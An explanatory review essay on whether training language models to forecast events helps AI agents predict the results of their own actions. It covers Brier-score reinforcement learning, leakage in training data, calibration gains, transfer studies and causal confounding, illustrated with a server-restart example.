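# Does learning to forecast events help AI agents plan and predict the results of their own actions?

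## How does forecasting an event differ from predicting what your own action will do?

Event forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as a 60% chance that a party wins the next election or a 5% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates this month. For decades, people did this work, either as professional forecasters or as traders on prediction markets, where a share pays out if the event happens and its price serves as a forecast. Researchers now give the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models have caught up with the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had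 led by 20 points.

Language models also work as agents, which act in steps. An agent runs a command or opens a web page, sees the result and chooses the next step, so it has to predict what its own actions will do. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect this skill to be connected to event forecasting. They write that "better predictions can lead to better actions" by companies and governments, and propose including event forecasting in the general training of language models so that agents reason better under uncertainty. They did not test whether such training has this effect.

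The question matters partly because of AI safety. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) tentatively argues for advancing "understanding" skills, including forecasting, ahead of "building" skills such as coding. Levy (2026) trained small language models to forecast in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy then argued in an essay, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, that forecasting is a safer direction than ever more autonomous agents and a route to "better planning and decision making" for people who ask models for advice. The case for both recommendations is weaker if forecasting practice makes the models themselves better planners, since planning is much of what makes an agent capable and possibly dangerous.

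### Three questions about one service

Take an engineer who looks after the payment service of an online shop. On Monday morning she asks: will this service go down this week? Her answer, say 20%, is an event forecast, a probability for something in the world that the forecaster does not control. She does have some control over the service, of course, but the question leaves it out. A colleague in another building could answer it just as well from the incident logs. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write such a forecast as

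$$P(Z = 1 \mid I_t), \quad t < \tau$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, $I_t$ is the information available when the forecaster answers, and $\tau$ is the later date on which the answer becomes known. No action of the engineer's appears in the formula. Whatever she and the rest of the on-call staff usually do in a bad week is already part of the 20%.

By noon the service is slowing down and she has the restart command ready. Now she asks: will it go down if I restart it now? This calls for an action-outcome prediction, a prediction of what will happen if the agent itself takes a given action in a given situation. The action has become an input. In the notation of *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), an environment in state $s_t$ receives an action $a_t$, moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, with probabilities

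$$P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The observation may not show how an action changed the state. Deleting a file, for example, changes the state but may print nothing useful. The screen might show that the engineer's restart succeeded even though it erased a queue of half-finished payments, so predicting what the screen will show is easier than predicting what the restart will do.

The two kinds of prediction also differ in how people can check them. The engineer can check Monday's forecast for the week on Sunday night, whatever she predicted. When she decides whether to restart the service, she sees only the result of the option she chooses. If she restarts it and it stays up, she never learns whether it would have stayed up anyway. Some software agents can avoid this problem by resetting a test copy and trying both options, but the engineer is working on a service that handles live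 payments.

A conditional forecast falls between the two because it contains an "if" but no action by the forecaster. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chances of a stock market crash. He puts such questions first among the open challenges for AI forecasters, which he thinks already equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. The forecaster here only observes the election, whereas an engineer deciding whether to restart a service would cause the change herself. Past records can mislead her about the effect of a restart, because services that got restarted were often failing already. Training can also include questions about actions. Levy's essay describes a model that practised partly on questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?", but the reported test used ordinary event questions,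 such as whether any model would reach a given score on a mathematics benchmark by a given date.

An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The engineer's might be her mental picture of which parts of the system depend on which, or a spare copy of the service she uses for testing. An AI agent's can be a second language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history so far and the agent's current action. If the action is a web search, it predicts the page of results. The world model can also be knowledge inside the agent itself. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a language model trained on records of interaction learns to predict both the next action and its consequences, with no need for a separate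 network.

Zhu uses "world model" more broadly than the definition above, including models that predict what comes next without being told the action, such as a model trained on ordinary video. Such a model averages over whatever people in the footage did, so Zhu considers it of limited use for planning. An ordinary event forecaster belongs in the same group. Forecasting companies use the term even more broadly. In FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, the "world model" is a web of linked event probabilities that the company's system uses to make its forecasts consistent with one another. That can improve a forecast about an election, but the web doesn't take an action by the person asking as input. From here on, "world model" refers only to models that take an action as input.

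The engineer is considering three repairs: restarting the service, undoing yesterday's software release, or moving everything to a larger machine. To choose one, she has to plan, which means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results before taking one. She needs an action-outcome prediction for each repair and a sense of how much each result matters, because an hour of lost payments may matter more to her than a missing feature. Agents that plan with a world model often predict where several sequences of actions would lead, take only the first step of the best sequence, look at what happened, and plan again.

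Her manager wants to know whether she will have the service healthy by six o'clock. Her answer is a success estimate, the probability an agent assigns to completing a task or plan. Like an event forecast, it concerns a yes-or-no question with a deadline. But it depends on her own skill and on repairs she has not thought of yet, so it is partly a judgement about herself.

The distinction can be confusing partly because forecasters can be agents too. Many of the systems that Xu and colleagues review run searches and call other software before they give a probability. A system that makes twenty searches before answering the Monday question has acted twenty times, but the searches change only the information it has and leave the payment service as it was.

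### Scoring a forecast and training on the score

The usual measure of an event forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. If the engineer forecasts a 20% chance of an outage and the service stays up all week, she scores $(0.2 - 0)^2 = 0.04$. If the service goes down, she scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

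Suppose the true chance of an outage is 20%. If she forecasts 20%, her expected score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Forecasting 10% gives an expected score of 0.17, and forecasting 0% gives 0.20. Both are worse, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

A good average score depends on two skills that could carry over to an agent's work separately. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated. Suppose there are two outages in ten weeks, and the engineer said 20% every week. She is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16. Her colleague noticed that four of those weeks contained a big software release. He said 50% for those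 four and 0% for the other six, and both outages fell in release weeks. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his average score is better, at 0.10, because he could tell risky weeks from safe ones. Statisticians call this sharpness, and Xu and colleagues, following earlier statistical work, describe the forecaster's goal as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Calibrated forecasts can be useless for choosing an action. Suppose three repairs work 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and an adviser gives each a 70% chance of working. If each repair is tried equally often over many breakdowns, about 70% of the attempts will succeed, so the adviser's forecasts will be calibrated. But they don't help anyone pick the best repair. A model that has only learned how much confidence to express in general would have the same problem.

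Developers train models on the Brier score using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward in *FutureWorld* (2026) is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, or −1, the worst possible value, if the model fails to give a valid probability. *FutureWorld* and Levy's thesis both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question many times and training strengthens the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose four attempts at the outage question give 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and no outage occurs that week. The rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.16 and −0.64, with an average of about −0.21, so training strengthens the reasoning behind the three lower forecasts and weakens the reasoning behind the 80% forecast.

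Training reinforces the 10% answer most, even if 20% was the right figure. Levy illustrates this with a die. One in six is the correct forecast for rolling a six, yet on any single roll a more extreme forecast scores higher if it happens to err in the direction of the result. Training therefore needs many questions for the luck to average out. The model's forecast also has no effect on the outcome used to score it, whereas an agent trained on tasks is rewarded for a result it helped bring about.

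### The chain from forecasts to results

Transfer means an improvement on one task caused by training on a different task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a modest case in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained a small language model to forecast, using about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, and its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) also improved on popular benchmarks outside its forecasting training. Transfer from forecasting to acting well is less direct, and if it happens through better prediction, it depends on a chain of four links.

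1. Training on event questions has to produce better event forecasts, including on questions unlike those the model practised on.
2. Better event forecasts have to bring better action-outcome predictions. An engineer who has learned that payment services fail in about one week out of five may know nothing new about what a restart does.
3. Better action-outcome predictions have to lead to a better choice among plans. If undoing the release was already her favourite repair at 70%, and a more accurate figure is 85%, she picks the same repair as before.
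4. A better choice has to lead to better results. She can pick the right repair and then mistype the command, or run out of time.

A break at any link stops the transfer, however strong the others are, so each link needs its own evidence. An excellent Brier score on elections, for example, is evidence only for the link from training to forecasts. Lee and colleagues suggest that an AI system doing science could estimate an experiment's chance of success before spending resources on it. That estimate would be useful, but it is already a prediction about the result of the system's own action, so the suggestion assumes the link from event forecasts to such predictions. They also describe an agent that consults a separate forecasting system. This might well help the agent, but it would not be transfer, because the model that acts would have learned nothing.

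A model that learns to forecast with search tools also practises searching, and may become a better agent for that reason alone, without getting better at predicting what its actions will do. If forecasting training did produce better agents, researchers would need to rule out this explanation before attributing the improvement to better prediction. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on event forecasts and then measured the same model as an agent. The existing evidence covers separate links between learning to forecast and acting well, and the following sections use it to test those links.

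## What does training on event forecasts change in a model, and how far do the changes spread?

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training models on event questions improves their forecasts, mostly using the same method. They collect questions whose outcomes are already known, hide the answers, ask a model for a probability, and reward it for being close to the outcome. The forecasts improve, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned. A better score can come from better-calibrated confidence, better searching, or a better understanding of how events tend to unfold, and each would help an agent differently.

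### From a news story to a reward

A language model generally has no information about events that happened after its training data ends. Researchers can therefore train it to forecast events from the recent past, such as an election held three months after that point, instead of waiting for new ones.

Chandak and colleagues started from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions about it, each with background, a rule for settling the question and a short answer. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). A second model removed 60% of the 745,000 candidates, usually because the article did not clearly settle the question, and further filters left about 52,000. Most earlier projects used yes-or-no questions from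 prediction markets, but a model can reason badly and still get half of those right, and training then rewards the bad reasoning. Questions with short answers, such as a prime minister's name, are much harder to get right by luck.

The next step was to remove leaks, because more than 40% of the selected questions gave away the answer in their text even though the instructions forbade it. The second model rewrote the offending passages, and a text search discarded any question that still contained its answer. The team then trained the same model separately on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways instead of reasoning. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasts, and training on only 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more.

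Chandak and colleagues give the model up to five short news passages with each question, all published at least a month before the question closes. They use a fixed archive because publishers update old articles and search engine rankings can reflect later events. Adding such passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18% even in models with no forecasting training.

Dates can leak answers in subtler ways. Suppose researchers build a test set in June, using only questions that events have already settled. "Will the minister resign by December?" gets in only if she has already resigned, so a model could score well by answering "yes" to every question like it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by testing only on questions that were originally due to close before the test set was built.

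Finally, the model answers and receives a reward. An open-ended answer consists of a name and a probability $q$ that the name is right. Chandak and colleagues adapt the Brier score to this, flipping it so that higher is better:

$$S(q) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

An answer given 60% probability scores 0.84 if it is right and -0.36 if it is wrong. An answer given 0% probability scores 0 either way.

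One study compared three rewards. The first gave 1 for a right answer and ignored the probability. Nothing in this reward limited the model's confidence, and its average $S$ fell below zero, worse than putting 0% on every answer. The second gave $S$ alone. This corrected the confidence, but the model began answering "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. The third gave $S$ plus 1 for a right answer. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy was the best of the three, and $S$ was as good as when the model trained on $S$ alone.

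A little algebra shows why the model gave up so often. Suppose its best guess has a chance $p$ of being right and it honestly reports $q = p$. Its expected score is

$$p\,[1-(1-p)^2] - (1-p)\,p^2 = p^2.$$

Without a bonus for right answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of $p^2$, or 0.01, hardly more than "Unknown". The bonus raises this to $p^2 + p$, or 0.11. Because the bonus does not depend on the stated probability $q$, an honest probability still gives the highest expected reward.

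The standard version of GRPO, the method described earlier, can also make a model overconfident. It strengthens the answers that beat their group's average, but it divides each answer's margin over that average by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose four attempts at a question give 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the event does not happen. The rewards differ by less than 0.002, so there is almost nothing to learn, yet after the division the 1% answer gets a push of about 1.1. In the earlier outage example, where the four attempts ranged from 10% to 80%, the best answer gets only about 0.8. A model that is already nearly certain therefore keeps moving towards 0% or 100%.

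Turtel and colleagues saw this after standard GRPO, when 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division the share was 8%, but some answers drifted between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so the team had to add penalties for both. The calibration improvements reported below depend on choices like these as well as on a reward that favours honest probabilities.

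### How much the forecasts improve

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The training set mixed 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with about 100,000 generated by a program, all in date order. They then tested the model on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all asked after the last training question had closed. The untrained model's Brier score was 0.215. Combining seven of the trained model's forecasts for each question gave a score of 0.190, which beat the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1. Market prices at the same moments scored 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap. Simulated bets on the forecasts also made a profit.

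Some of that gain could come from combining several forecasts, which reduces noise. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Future-as-Label* with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5,120 questions. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, the untrained model scored 0.247 with a single forecast and 0.239 with the median of seven. The trained model scored 0.179 with a single forecast, a larger difference than combining forecasts can explain.

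Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 302 questions from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training articles. It had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size, and named the right answer more often than a related model with 235 billion parameters. On FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of the models compared, although only 86 questions there were suitable. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older 8-billion-parameter model, by 25 percentage points. Small models seem to have a lot of unused forecasting ability that a fairly small amount of training can bring out.

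*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, trained the largest model in these experiments, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Mantic's research agents gathered evidence on each question beforehand. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and a program calculated the probability from them. The model was tested on a 2025 Metaculus tournament, scored so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest general models in the comparison. Without the prepared research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points, and the model's score remained below 38.6.

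In the Mantic run, the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it had practised on events from the same months and later, so it could have picked up facts that helped, such as who won an election that a test question touched on. The two teams led by Turtel avoided this problem by making every test forecast later than the training data, and they also found clear gains, so the general result does not depend on the Mantic run.

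### Better confidence

The easiest change to demonstrate is better calibration. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers usually sort the forecasts by probability into ten groups, measure the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps. In *Future-as-Label*, this error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on the Metaculus questions. In Turtel and colleagues' earlier model, it fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

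Better calibration seems to account for much of the improvement in Brier score when the starting model is badly overconfident, and for much less when it isn't. A Brier score combines a penalty for miscalibration with a remainder that depends on how well the model tells likely events from unlikely ones. If the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency is about the same in all ten groups of forecasts, the penalty is roughly the square of the calibration error. For *Future-as-Label*, that gives a penalty of 0.047 before training and 0.011 after, so calibration accounts for 0.036 of the total improvement of 0.068. For the earlier Polymarket model, the same calculation gives only 0.004 out of 0.025. These estimates are crude because the real gaps vary from group to group.

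In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, training improved a model's confidence without improving its answer. Asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff by the end of July 2025, the untrained model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. The right answer was India. Later in training the model still got it wrong, but its confidence was down to 60%. An agent that was less confident when wrong might check its work more often, or ask a person before doing something drastic, but it would be no better at working out which of its options was right.

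### Better searching

In the experiments described so far, researchers or separate programs supplied the evidence, so the gains can't come from better searching. Other projects have the model do the searching, which makes them more like agent training but also makes their results harder to interpret.

In *FutureWorld*, a system prepares up to 500 yes-or-no questions every evening about events due the next day. The model has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The following evening, the system looks up what happened, calculates the rewards and updates the model, training its search queries as well as its forecasts. Answers cannot leak because the events have not happened yet. But the system could not find outcomes in time for an average of 36% of questions, which it discarded. Over eight days of training, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters became more accurate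 and better calibrated, and their Brier scores improved.

The experiment can't show whether the models learned to search better or to judge better. The search results could also include prediction-market sites, so a model could raise its score by finding the odds and repeating them. That would be a good way to forecast an election, but it wouldn't help an agent decide whether to restart a payment service, because no market quotes odds on that.

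Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an archive of 18.8 million dated articles in which an agent can research a past event as it stood on a given day. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate the research and forecasts of a much larger one. On 230 later events, the trained model made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4 before training. Its Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 when questions have several possible answers, fell from 0.924 to 0.749. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771, so this large improvement took the model from worse than even guessing to only slightly better.

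Ye and colleagues also followed twelve existing models as news about each event came in. The number of searches a model made correlated only weakly with how much its forecasts improved (0.31). How much of the new evidence it wrote down in its notes correlated more strongly with improvement (0.74). Neither figure is precise, because the sample was only twelve models.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest attempt to separate searching from judgement. They gave models eleven tools for looking up prices, indicators and news, and asked them to predict a company's return over a period of between one day and about six months. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction wrong, and otherwise scored up to 100 depending on how close it came to the size of the move. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 24.0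 to 47.0 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 27.4 to 54.7. Assuming that recent trends would continue scored 42.0, and the best of the large general models they tested scored 52.4.

Training raised the smaller model's score more through better use of evidence than through better searching. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues removed the model's reasoning and kept only the material it had looked up. The untrained version scored 23.1 with its own material and 31.2 with the material the trained version had found, a gain of about 8 points from better searching. The trained version scored 44.6 with that same material, another 13 points from better use of the evidence. Training also raised the typical number of tool calls per forecast from 4 to 17, and the trained model made about 11 calls on easy questions and 24 on hard ones.

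Better searching could still help an agent. For example, a coding agent that has learned to read the logs before changing anything will probably make fewer mistakes.

### Better knowledge of how events unfold

The share-price experiment also gives some idea of how much the trained model had learned about particular cases. The untrained models predicted price moves that were far too small, with the smaller model's typically about a seventh of the real size. Multiplying all of the smaller model's forecasts by one well-chosen number raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and using a separate number for each forecasting period raised it to 34.2. A simple correction that ignores which company is being forecast therefore achieved nearly half of the total improvement from training, which raised the score to 47.0.

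The rest depended on the case. Shuffling the trained model's forecasts among companies within the same forecasting period lowered the score to 28.3. Recent facts could not explain the result either, because the last training outcome dated from December 2023 and the first test forecast from May 2025. Whatever the model had learned about reading this kind of evidence was still useful sixteen months later.

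Two things weaken this. First, Guo and colleagues used the known outcomes to select the main test questions, keeping only those where the evidence available at the time had pointed towards what later happened. In the final test period, only 130 of 412 candidates passed. On all 412, the larger trained model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2. It still led, but the smaller one scored 25.9, below the 28.3 from assuming that trends continue. Second, most of the learning came from imitation. The models first copied worked examples from a teacher that could see the answers, with the obvious hindsight filtered out. This took the smaller model to 40.7, and rewards for its own forecasts then added 6 points. With rewards alone, it reached only 25.3.

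OpenForecaster's gains suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Chandak and colleagues examined its answers to 207 questions and found that accuracy rose from 22% to 33% on world news, which had only 20 questions, and did not change on sport. Asked who would lead the 2025 Tour de France after stage eight, the model named the wrong rider with 10% confidence before training and the right one, Tadej Pogačar, with 60% confidence afterwards. On the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York, its answer changed from the right candidate to the wrong one. Training on news from 2024 and early 2025 also teaches a model recent facts, such as who holds which office, which help it answer questions about the following summer even if it hasn't learned how cabinet reshuffles or trade disputes usually go.

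This general knowledge might well help an agent. If it has learned that official deadlines usually slip, it may plan for a late delivery. But the knowledge is about what happens when other people act as they usually do, and the experiments do not show whether a model can use it to predict the results of an unusual action of its own.

### From forecasting questions to other tasks

Improvements from forecasting practice don't always carry over to a new question format, even though that is the smallest change from the training questions. *FutureWorld*'s models practised only on yes-or-no questions, yet they also improved on a daily test that included multiple-choice questions and numerical predictions. Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of one model on 20,000 questions each, using open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or half of each. Open-ended practice raised accuracy on open-ended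 questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Yes-or-no practice helped on the Metaculus questions but barely helped on open-ended ones. The mixture was the best compromise, so OpenForecaster's final training included 2,000 Metaculus questions.

This gain is surprisingly narrow, since "Who will be prime minister?" and "Will she be prime minister?" require much the same knowledge of politics. Perhaps the main difficulty is thinking of candidates in the first case and weighing a single claim in the second. If so, what the models learned depends more on the form of the question than one would like, and predicting the results of an agent's own actions is a much bigger change from the training task than rewording a question.

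OpenForecaster's long-range forecasts became more consistent with one another. The test used questions about events up to 2028, without any news, and checked whether the probabilities obeyed basic logic. For instance, the chance of two things both happening can't exceed the chance of either one. The amount a trader could earn by betting against the inconsistencies fell by 44%, and a second, statistical measure of inconsistency fell by 19%.

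The improvement varied widely between checks. On the check for "A and B", the possible trading profit fell by 78%. On a check involving conditional probabilities, such as the chance of B if A happens, it fell by 23%, and the statistical measure changed by only 3%. On a longer chain of conditions, the profit fell by 13% and the statistical measure didn't change. Conditional forecasts improved least, and they are the event forecasts most like the questions an agent asks. This is not encouraging, but it is only a hint, because the checks measure consistency rather than accuracy.

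Better calibration is the change that spreads furthest beyond forecasting. Without access to news, OpenForecaster was better calibrated than it was before forecasting training on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). Chandak and colleagues suggest using this to reduce made-up answers, for example by having the model reply "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%. The skill probably spreads because putting a number on one's confidence is the same task whether the question is about chemistry or the next prime minister.

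They also write that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and update its picture of the world correctly, and that training at a larger scale "may lead to emergent improvements in such capabilities". These capabilities would be valuable in an agent, but the improvement is so far a conjecture. In their experiments, accuracy and Brier scores kept improving with more training questions, up to the 52,000 they had, but that comparison tested only forecasting.

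The same is true of nearly everything in this literature, as a list of the tests shows.

| Study | Evidence | Forecasting tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Supplied | Polymarket questions | Simulated bets |
| *Future-as-Label* | Supplied | Metaculus and generated questions | None |
| Chandak and colleagues | Supplied | News questions, FutureX, Metaculus, long-range consistency | Calibration on three question-answering benchmarks |
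| Thinking Machines | Supplied | Metaculus tournament | None |
| *FutureWorld* | Model searches | New questions in four formats | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Model searches | Later Polymarket events | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Model searches | Share-price returns | None |

None of these teams used the trained model on a website, a codebase or any other task in which its actions change what it is trying to predict. In the closest work, the model acts like an agent during training, but its output is still a forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, gives a model tools and a notebook and has it return to the same question on a series of dates. The model earns a Brier reward each time, plus a reward for using the tools and the notebook in the correct format. The paper includes a proof that honest forecasting still earns the most reward, as long as no outcome leaks. This training gives the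 model practice in keeping notes and revising its views over a long task, which ordinary agents also need to do.

Without a direct test, the best evidence comes from models trained on other subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy fields such as law and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

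Since those 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled version. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different field. None improved significantly on problems from the other two fields combined, and the copies trained on mathematics and programming got significantly worse at them. A different training algorithm gave much the same result. When they started from another model, training produced a small gain of 1.4 points outside the field, compared with 6.5 points inside it. The gap widened as training went on.

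These findings are consistent with the good results on OpenForecaster's calibration. Hu and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly, while Chandak and colleagues' claim is about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. That match can improve even if the model gets no more answers right. Together, the two studies suggest that forecasting practice is more likely to improve an agent's calibration than its accuracy.

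One result in *Breaking Barriers* could support the case for transfer, because gains carried over between fields that call for similar reasoning. Mathematics practice helped with programming, and the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved significantly at mathematics. Forecasting from news resembles the knowledge-heavy questions, with patchy evidence and no fixed method, and much of what agents do today is programming. Hu and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning includes the skills needed for stricter reasoning, so practising the first also helps with the second. If so, forecasting practice might help a coding agent. But the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions became worse at those questions, so it is hard to argue that it had become a better reasoner in general. The models were also small, and none of the 16 benchmarks covered forecasting or agent tasks.

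## Why can an accurate forecaster be wrong about the effects of acting?

A model whose event forecasts were as accurate as its information allowed could still give bad advice about what to do. Records of what people did and what happened next mix the effects of their choices with their reasons for choosing, and a model can forecast very well without separating the two. Skill at forecasting events may therefore not carry over to predicting the results of actions.

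### Reading the restart records

Say the engineer's company runs many servers, and 20% of them are failing at any given check. Operators look at each server's condition and restart 90% of the failing ones and 10% of the healthy ones. A failing server has an outage 80% of the time if they leave it alone and 40% of the time if they restart it. A healthy server has an outage 5% of the time either way. Over 1,000 checks, that gives:

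| Server's state | Operators' choice | Checks | Outages | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Restart | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| Failing | Leave alone | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Healthy | Restart | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Healthy | Leave alone | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Now suppose the company's log records only the operators' choice and the result, not the server's state. Outages followed 76 of 260 restarts (29%) and 52 of 740 checks without a restart (7%). A forecaster who learns from this log will predict a 29% chance of an outage after a restart and 7% otherwise, and will be perfectly calibrated. Anyone who reads those forecasts as the effects of restarting will conclude that restarts make outages four times as likely.

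In fact, restarts halve the risk of an outage for failing servers and don't change it for healthy ones. If the operators restarted all 1,000 servers, 80 of the failing ones and 40 of the healthy ones would have outages, a rate of 12%. If they restarted none, the rate would be 20%. Under their current habits the rate is 12.8%, so a manager who banned restarts because of the forecasts would raise it to 20%.

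The forecaster gave a correct answer to the wrong question. $P(\text{outage} \mid \text{restart})$ is the outage rate among servers that operators happened to restart. The engineer needs $P(\text{outage} \mid do(\text{restart}))$, the rate if someone restarts servers whatever their state. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention, something set by choice rather than observed. With $o$ for an outage, $a$ for the action and $s$ for the server's state, the two quantities are

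$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(o \mid a, s)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(o \mid a, s)\,P(s).$$

The two averages differ only in their weights. Among the servers that operators restarted, 69% were failing, so the average from the log is $0.69 \times 0.40 + 0.31 \times 0.05 = 0.29$. Among all servers, 20% are failing, so the average is $0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.12$.

Training on the Brier score does not correct the mistake and can cause it. On these records, the forecaster who gives 29% and 7% has an average score of 0.102. One who gave 12% after a restart and 20% otherwise, the right figures for choosing a policy, would get a worse score, 0.122. Reinforcement learning on this score would therefore push a model away from the numbers the engineer needs. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) proves more generally that the best possible forecaster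 on observational records answers "what if" questions with associations, unless its information accounts for every common cause of the action and the outcome.

### What repairs the error

The simplest fix is to include each server's state in the log. The same forecasting method then gives 40% against 80% for failing servers and 5% either way for healthy ones, which makes the right choice obvious. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states that conditioning on an action and performing it give the same probabilities when the agent also conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome.

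If nobody can see which servers are failing, the engineer can run an experiment by flipping a coin for each server and restarting it on heads. The coin flip doesn't depend on a server's state, so about 20% of each group will be failing. Outage rates in the plain log will then be 12% for the restarted servers and 20% for the others. The drawback is that some failing servers won't be restarted.

She can also recover the whole table without seeing any server's state, by using what she already knows about how the servers work. Suppose she knows the operators' restart habits, how many servers are failing, and that healthy servers have outages 5% of the time whether or not anyone restarts them. She can then work out that 80 of the 260 restarts were on healthy servers, which account for 4 of the 76 outages among restarted servers. The other 72 outages came from the 180 failing servers that were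 restarted, so their outage risk was 40%. The same subtraction for the 740 servers left alone gives 16 outages among 20 failing servers, or 80%.

She could not have learned this from the log alone, however long it was. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives the example that records of who was sick and who saw a doctor are not enough to determine whether sickness leads to visits or visits lead to sickness. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that someone who knows which things affect which, but is wrong about how often they occur, may still mispredict the effects of an intervention. The engineer's subtraction depended as much on the outage counts as on her knowledge of healthy servers. Forecasting practice can supply good estimates of what usually happens, which are part of what is needed to predict the effects of acting.

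Forecasting practice should therefore carry over to acting when the agent knows whatever drove past choices, even if it doesn't know everything about the server. If the operators had restarted machines on a fixed timetable, regardless of the machines' condition, the plain log would have been enough. If they used a dashboard to decide, an agent that reads the same dashboard can learn from their records, while one that reads only a weekly summary will probably be misled.

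But a forecaster can have the information and still not use it. Bai tested four forecasting models that learn from sequences of numbers, such as sales or temperatures, and let users enter a planned future price or dose to see how the forecast changes. Each model predicted the effect of raising a control variable, once after each of two kinds of history. In one, a third factor drove both the control and the outcome, and in the other, the control varied at random. A model that had worked out the true effect would give the same answer both times. When the third factor was hidden, the answers differed by 0.57 to 0.95 on average, compared with a true effect of 1.

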